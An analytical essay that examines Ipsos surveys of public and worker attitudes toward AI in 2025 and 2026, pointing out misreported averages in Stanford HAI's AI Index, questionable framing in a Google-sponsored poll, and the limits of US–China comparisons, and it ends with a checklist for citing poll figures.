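In 2026, 62% of workers thought AI was likely to change how they do their job within five years, and 35% thought it was likely to replace their job. The share who thought replacement was likely was 64% in Thailand and 25% in the United States.

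"Expected" is a little strong, because Ipsos counts "somewhat likely" answers together with "very likely" ones. In 2025, 11% thought replacement very likely and 25% thought it somewhat likely, for a total of 36%.

It is also unclear what respondents understand by "replace". In Thailand, 74% thought in 2025 that AI was likely to replace their job, and 60% thought it would make their job better. If both questions went to the same workers, at least 34% must have given both answers. They probably did not all expect to become unemployed. Some may have meant that AI would take over the dull parts of their work, and others may tend to agree with whatever a survey asks.

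Workers were much more hopeful about their own jobs than the public was about the national job market:

| Expected effect of AI in the next 3–5 years | Better, 2025 | Worse, 2025 | Better, 2026 | Worse, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My job | 38% | 16% | 40% | 15% |
| The job market | 31% | 35% | 29% | 40% |

Part of this gap may arise because Ipsos asked only people with a job about "my job", but asked everyone, including students and the unemployed, about the job market. This can't be the whole explanation. In the US, 59% of adults told Pew they work for pay. If a similar share of Ipsos respondents, 60%, have a job, and those workers were as hopeful about the job market as about their own jobs in 2026, then about 78% of everyone else would have had to expect a worse job market to produce the average of 40%. That is hard to believe. Many workers must therefore have been gloomier about the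 job market than about their own jobs.

People who expect AI to improve their own job but worsen the job market may be right. If AI makes an accountant faster, the accountant's job may improve while the firm stops hiring juniors. The market gets worse for everyone looking for work even if only a minority of jobs are lost or left unfilled.

People also tend to be more optimistic about themselves than about others. In a Pew survey of Americans, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on themselves. The same people answered both questions, so the gap can't come from the sample. The gap could still be partly realistic, because a retired person, for example, can worry about AI's effect on society without having a job at risk.

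Pessimism about the job market rose from 35% to 40%, a large change for an average across countries. Adding New Zealand, which wasn't in the 2025 survey, accounts for only about half a point of the rise. Ipsos found that 58% of respondents there expected a worse job market, although 57% of workers said AI saved them time.

A poll can look more balanced when it offers fewer answers. In the survey Ipsos conducted for Google in fall 2025, respondents split 50–50 over whether AI at work would create jobs and help workers or eliminate jobs and hurt them. The Monitor also lets people answer that the job market will stay the same. Among those in the 2026 edition who expected a change, about 42% expected an improvement.

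Results for workers are less precise than the printed sample sizes suggest. In 2025 Ipsos printed the full base of 23,216 people under its chart on "my job", with a note that only people with a job had answered. In a country with 500 respondents, 300 might be working. The credibility interval would then widen from 5 points to about 6.5, and the threshold for a meaningful change between two years would rise from 7 points to about 9. The share of workers in Thailand who expect AI to replace their job fell by 10 points between 2025 and 2026, only just above that threshold.

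### Daily life

In 2026 an average of 54% agreed that AI products and services had profoundly changed their daily life in the past three to five years, and 66% expected them to do so in the next three to five.

In spring 2025, 39% of Americans in the Monitor agreed that AI had already profoundly changed their daily life. Weeks earlier, Pew had found that only 34% of Americans had ever used ChatGPT. Respondents probably take "profoundly" less strongly than they would in conversation, and some may agree with the statement's general idea without weighing each word. They may also count maps, film recommendations and other software that uses AI, and Ipsos's online respondents probably use more technology than the average American.

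Workers answer questions about time saved at work from experience, which makes their answers more informative than forecasts. In 2026, 62% of workers said AI had saved them time. But this is their own estimate, and it doesn't show whether they produced more, or whether they subtracted the time they spent correcting mistakes.

Such percentages also depend on whether they include people who don't use AI. In Pew's 2026 survey, 61% of chatbot users thought chatbots helped their productivity, but they made up only 30% of all American adults, because half of adults don't use chatbots. Among employed Americans, 38% used chatbots for tasks at work.

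In the Monitor, 63% of workers used AI tools that they did not always trust, and 31% did not check the tools' work. At most 31% of workers did both, and possibly none did, because those who skipped the checks could all be people who trust the tools. The percentages therefore don't establish that workers are passing on output they distrust.

Expectations for other parts of life were mixed in 2025. While 38% of respondents expected AI to improve their health, 13% expected it to make their health worse. For their country's economy, the shares were 34% and 23%. Singaporeans were the most hopeful about their economy, at 57%, while only 29% of South Koreans expected AI to help theirs. South Koreans were also the most pessimistic about the job market, with 53% expecting it to get worse, so their excitement about AI must come from something other than hopes for work or growth.

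Disinformation was a greater worry, with 40% expecting AI to make disinformation online worse and 29% expecting an improvement. Ipsos's chart shows that in 12 of the 30 countries, including Thailand, India, Argentina and South Africa, more people expected an improvement than a deterioration. This contradicts Ipsos's statement in the report's introduction that almost every country expects AI to make disinformation worse.

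## How the figures are used in AI policy debates, and how to check them

Many of the Monitor's figures reach policy debates through the public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index. In the latest edition of the Index, one of the main figures doesn't match the survey it comes from.

### A four-point rise that Ipsos did not find

In April 2026 Stanford HAI reported that the global share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The 59% figure comes from the Monitor's spring 2025 interviews, but Ipsos published an average of 56% for those interviews, which matches the average of the 30 national results in its report.

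Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos also supplied Chinese data for 2025 that may not appear in its published reports. China would raise the average, but one country among 31 can't raise it by 3 points. Even if every Chinese respondent had agreed, the average would have been

(30 × 56 + 100) / 31 ≈ 57%.

The average could reach 59% only if 149% of Chinese respondents had agreed. Allowing for rounding in both averages lowers that to about 119%, which is still impossible.

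Nine of the eleven 2025 averages in the Index's chart pass this test. The table shows two that pass and the two that fail.

| Average agreeing, 2025 | Ipsos, 30 countries | AI Index | Highest possible with China added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products make me excited | 52% | 53% | 54% |
| I trust companies using AI to protect my data | 48% | 48% | 50% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 56% | 59% | 57% |
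| I trust people not to discriminate | 45% | 55% | 47% |

The 55% for trust in people matches the Index's figure for trust in AI, so it may be a copying error. It hides the gap Ipsos found between the two.

Other ways of averaging don't produce 59% either. The median country's figure was 53%, and weighting countries by population would give well over 60%, because India, China and Indonesia have large populations and enthusiastic respondents.

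Average optimism rose from 54.4% to 56.0% across the 30 countries in the 2025 edition, all of which Ipsos had also surveyed in 2024. In the opening message of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*, the Index's co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, correctly wrote that global optimism rose in 2025, but the rise was less than half as large as the published one.

On November 25, 2026, Stanford HAI's web page for the chapter still gave the 59% figure, without a correction or explanation. The page does differ from the April report's highlights on another figure. According to the highlights, experts expect generative AI to assist 80% of American work hours by 2030, but the web page and the body of the report both give 18%.

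In June 2026 the new Monitor put the average for "more benefits than drawbacks" at 55%. Ipsos's own average fell by only 1 point in a year, although comparing the 55% with the Index's 59% would suggest a 4-point fall. The share declined in 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos compares. If it rose in all of the other 11, chance alone would produce at least 17 declines about one time in six, so the count is weak evidence of a general decline.

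### The gap between China and the United States

In the 2024 wave, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products. Stanford HAI put both figures in the highlights of the 2025 AI Index. David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, then used Stanford's figures in the American debate over regulation.

*Stanford Survey Reveals 'Great Divide' in Global AI Optimism*, a BitcoinEthereumNews article on the Stanford results, quotes a post by Sacks from November 10, 2025: "This is what those EA billionaires bought with their propaganda money." EA stands for effective altruism, a movement whose wealthy supporters fund research and advocacy on the risks of AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Sacks had cited Stanford's research on AI optimism in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce.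 That month Sacks also warned that American pessimism could lead to overregulation, according to a podcast summary by Shortform (2026).

The summary attributes the 83% and 39% to "a Stanford poll", but Ipsos conducted it. The summary also describes the figures as the shares who believe that AI will do more good than harm, whereas Ipsos's statement was about products and services using AI. Someone who likes translation apps and worries about autonomous weapons could agree with that statement and still expect AI to do more harm than good. The interviews were also more than 20 months old by then, and Ipsos had published a newer American figure, 42%, in June 2025.

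The Monitor gives little support to the claim that donor-funded campaigns made Americans pessimistic about AI. The American share rose from 35% in the first wave to 39% in 2024 and 42% in 2025. It might have risen faster without the campaigns, but the survey can't show that. Canadians (40%) and the Dutch (36%) were about as skeptical as Americans in 2024, so American politics alone would leave much of the Western pattern unexplained.

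#### What the comparison can bear

In 2026 the gap was slightly wider, at 85% to 38%, which is far too large to be sampling noise.

The American sample is representative, while the Chinese one reflects only the "connected" public. Suppose the Chinese respondents represent half of the country's adults, and the other half like AI no more than Americans do. Using the 2024 figures, the Chinese share would then be (83 + 39) / 2 = 61%, still 22 points above the American one. Even if nobody in the other half agreed, the Chinese share would be 41.5%, above the American 39%. The connected sample could therefore account for half the gap, but hardly for all of it.

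This calculation assumes that the respondents answer candidly and as other connected Chinese people would. Some people may hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. Pew's 2025 survey can't serve as a check because it did not include China.

*Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, cites an unnamed survey in which 69% of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks. That is 16 points below Ipsos's 2026 figure for China, perhaps because "risks" sounds more serious than "drawbacks", but still about 30 points above the American figure.

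American skepticism about AI is well established. In the recent Pew survey that Roser cites, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. For the rest of the world, Gallup, another polling company, has a newer survey of 37 countries. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighed concern across these countries, but that worry was high in Western ones. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults were positive than negative in 34 of the 37.

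The evidence suggests that connected Chinese people are much more positive about AI products than Americans are, but it doesn't show that 83% of all Chinese people are positive about them.

#### Pessimism as a handicap

The argument that pessimism puts a country at a disadvantage doesn't depend on the exact size of the gap. Much of the economic gain from a technology comes from using it widely, and people who expect little from AI may learn to use it later and may elect politicians who restrict it. In 2024, 72% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve their economy, compared with fewer than 25% of Americans. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that people in emerging economies, who are more optimistic, use AI more than people in advanced ones and are more likely to have had training in it (50% versus 32%).

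But those figures come from online samples that overrepresent graduates in emerging economies. Stanford HAI notes that data on whole populations show the opposite pattern. In those data, AI adoption rises with national income per person, so it is higher in the rich countries where people are skeptical of AI.

Sacks also estimates that the United States leads China by about six months in AI models and two years in chips, so it still leads despite its pessimism. The lead could still shrink, though not necessarily because of regulation. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is catching up for reasons other than too much American regulation. Xinhua even lists stronger legal safeguards among the possible reasons for Chinese optimism. As a state news agency, it has an interest in praising Chinese law, but the idea is plausible because people may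 welcome a technology more readily if they think someone is controlling it.

The Monitor supports one part of the handicap argument, that Americans are unusually skeptical of AI. It doesn't measure whether skepticism slows adoption or whether regulation causes a country to lose its lead.

#### Nervousness as a demand for safeguards

The same survey can support the opposite policy. If about half of respondents are nervous about AI, fewer than half trust companies with their data, and most want companies to disclose their use of AI, a government could reasonably conclude that the public wants protection. Some American officials seem to agree. In a survey of about 1,000 local policymakers described in Stanford HAI's 2025 Index, 73.7% said in 2023 that the government should regulate AI, up from 55.7% in 2022.

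Nervousness about AI is a poor measure of public demand for safeguards such as disclosure. Across the 30 countries in the 2025 edition, the correlation between nervousness and support for disclosure is only about 0.17, and without Japan it is slightly negative. In South Korea, 40% were nervous and 85% wanted disclosure, while in India 65% were nervous and 67% wanted disclosure. Anyone arguing for safeguards should therefore cite a question about safeguards, which can show support even where most people aren't nervous.

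### The survey that Ipsos conducts for Google

Google, which develops and sells AI, pays Ipsos to run a separate yearly survey, *Our Life with AI*. The Ipsos release of January 15, 2026, presents the third edition. The first, published in 2024, covered 17 countries, and the second and third each covered 21.

For the third edition, Ipsos interviewed about 21,000 adults online between September 22 and October 10, 2025, roughly 1,000 in each country. The countries included Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates but not China. Ipsos drew its American respondents from a panel of randomly recruited members. In the other countries it used volunteer panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people while they are browsing the web. Differences between Americans and everyone else could therefore partly reflect how the samples were recruited.

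Ipsos gives a credibility interval of 3.8 points for each country, or 5.3 after adjusting for weighting. Weighting makes a sample less precise because some respondents count for more than others. The 3.5-point interval that Ipsos states for samples of 1,000 people in the Monitor may therefore be too narrow.

On average, 66% of respondents had used an AI tool in the past year, ranging from 46% in Japan to 88% in Nigeria. When asked to choose, 57% said technology companies were introducing AI responsibly and 43% said irresponsibly. Among Americans, 36% said responsibly and 58% said irresponsibly.

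The release highlights growing use, excitement about many applications and a preference for innovation. Its only caution is that respondents are split on whether AI will help or hurt workers. Answers to the full questionnaire show much more worry. 48% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity by 2050, including 22% who thought it very or extremely likely. Of eight possible dangers, respondents were most concerned about criminals and other bad actors using AI, which they rated 7.5 out of 10 on average. The release mentions neither result, but Ipsos published the whole questionnaire, so readers can find what the release leaves out.

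#### Science or regulation

Ipsos asked which of two options was more important, "even if neither is exactly right". Under the heading "Lean towards innovation", it reports that 58% chose "fostering advancements in science, medicine, and other fields through AI innovation" and 41% chose "protecting industries that may be impacted by AI through AI regulation".

Each answer combines a goal with a way of reaching it. One pairs innovation with medicine, which almost everyone values, while the other pairs regulation with protecting industries, which can sound like shielding old companies from competition. Someone who wants rules against fraud, or safety tests for medical AI, has no good answer. They might well pick medicine and be counted as preferring innovation to regulation. If Ipsos gave half of the respondents a choice between "protecting patients through AI regulation" and "increasing company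 profits through AI innovation", the result would probably be very different.

Stanford HAI's AI Index shortens the question further, to "AI innovation vs. AI regulation" in the chart's title. It prints the chart twice, first beside a passage on a different question, whether AI will create or eliminate jobs.

The results by country show that enthusiasm about AI can coexist with support for regulation. Regulation was most popular in India, where 54% chose it and 69% were entirely or mostly excited about AI. In France, only 35% chose regulation and 43% were excited.

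In a second American survey from 2025, the Civic Health and Institutions Project, or CHIP50, asked people in all 50 states whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough. The question did not mention medicine or industries.

| Americans, 2025 | More common answer | Less common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos for Google | Science and medicine through innovation: 53% | Protecting industries through regulation: 44% |
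| CHIP50 | Federal regulation will not go far enough: 41% | Federal regulation will go too far: 27% |

Someone can value medical research more than protecting industries and also fear that federal rules will be too weak, so the more common answers to the two questions don't contradict each other.

CHIP50's question is closer to the policy debate, but it asks people to predict what the government will do, so it measures their expectations as well as their wishes. About a third were unsure, and 60% of the rest feared too little regulation. In every state, this fear was more common than the fear of too much regulation. It was most common among people aged 65 and over (51%), and more common among college graduates (46%) than among people with a high school education or less (34%). Stanford HAI found no significant difference by party.

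CHIP50 is the better source on whether Americans fear too much or too little regulation. The Google survey shows that many people value AI for science and medicine, but it can't show that they oppose regulation.

### A checklist for citing a figure

A careful citation fits in one sentence: "In an online Ipsos poll in March and April 2026, 38% of Americans and 85% of connected Chinese respondents agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks." To write one, check the following:

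1. Wave: give the interview dates. Verbit, a company blogging about AI optimism, presented the 83% and 39% from 2024 as figures for 2026.
2. Wording: repeat the statement or question as closely as possible, and say whether people could choose a middle answer.
3. Sample: say whether it was representative or "connected", and check that the method stayed the same. India's did not in 2026.
4. Set of countries: call the average a country average, and compare years only across the same countries.
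5. Sponsor: name whoever paid for the survey as well as whoever conducted it. Stanford reprinted the Monitor's figures but did not collect them.
6. Original chart: find the figure in Ipsos's own chart, even if the quotation comes from Ipsos.

The last check matters because Ipsos's summaries can be wrong too. In the introduction to the 2026 Monitor, Ipsos wrote that at least two in three people in every market think AI's benefits outweigh its environmental costs. The chart in the same report shows that an average of 49% think so, and only 26% in Canada.
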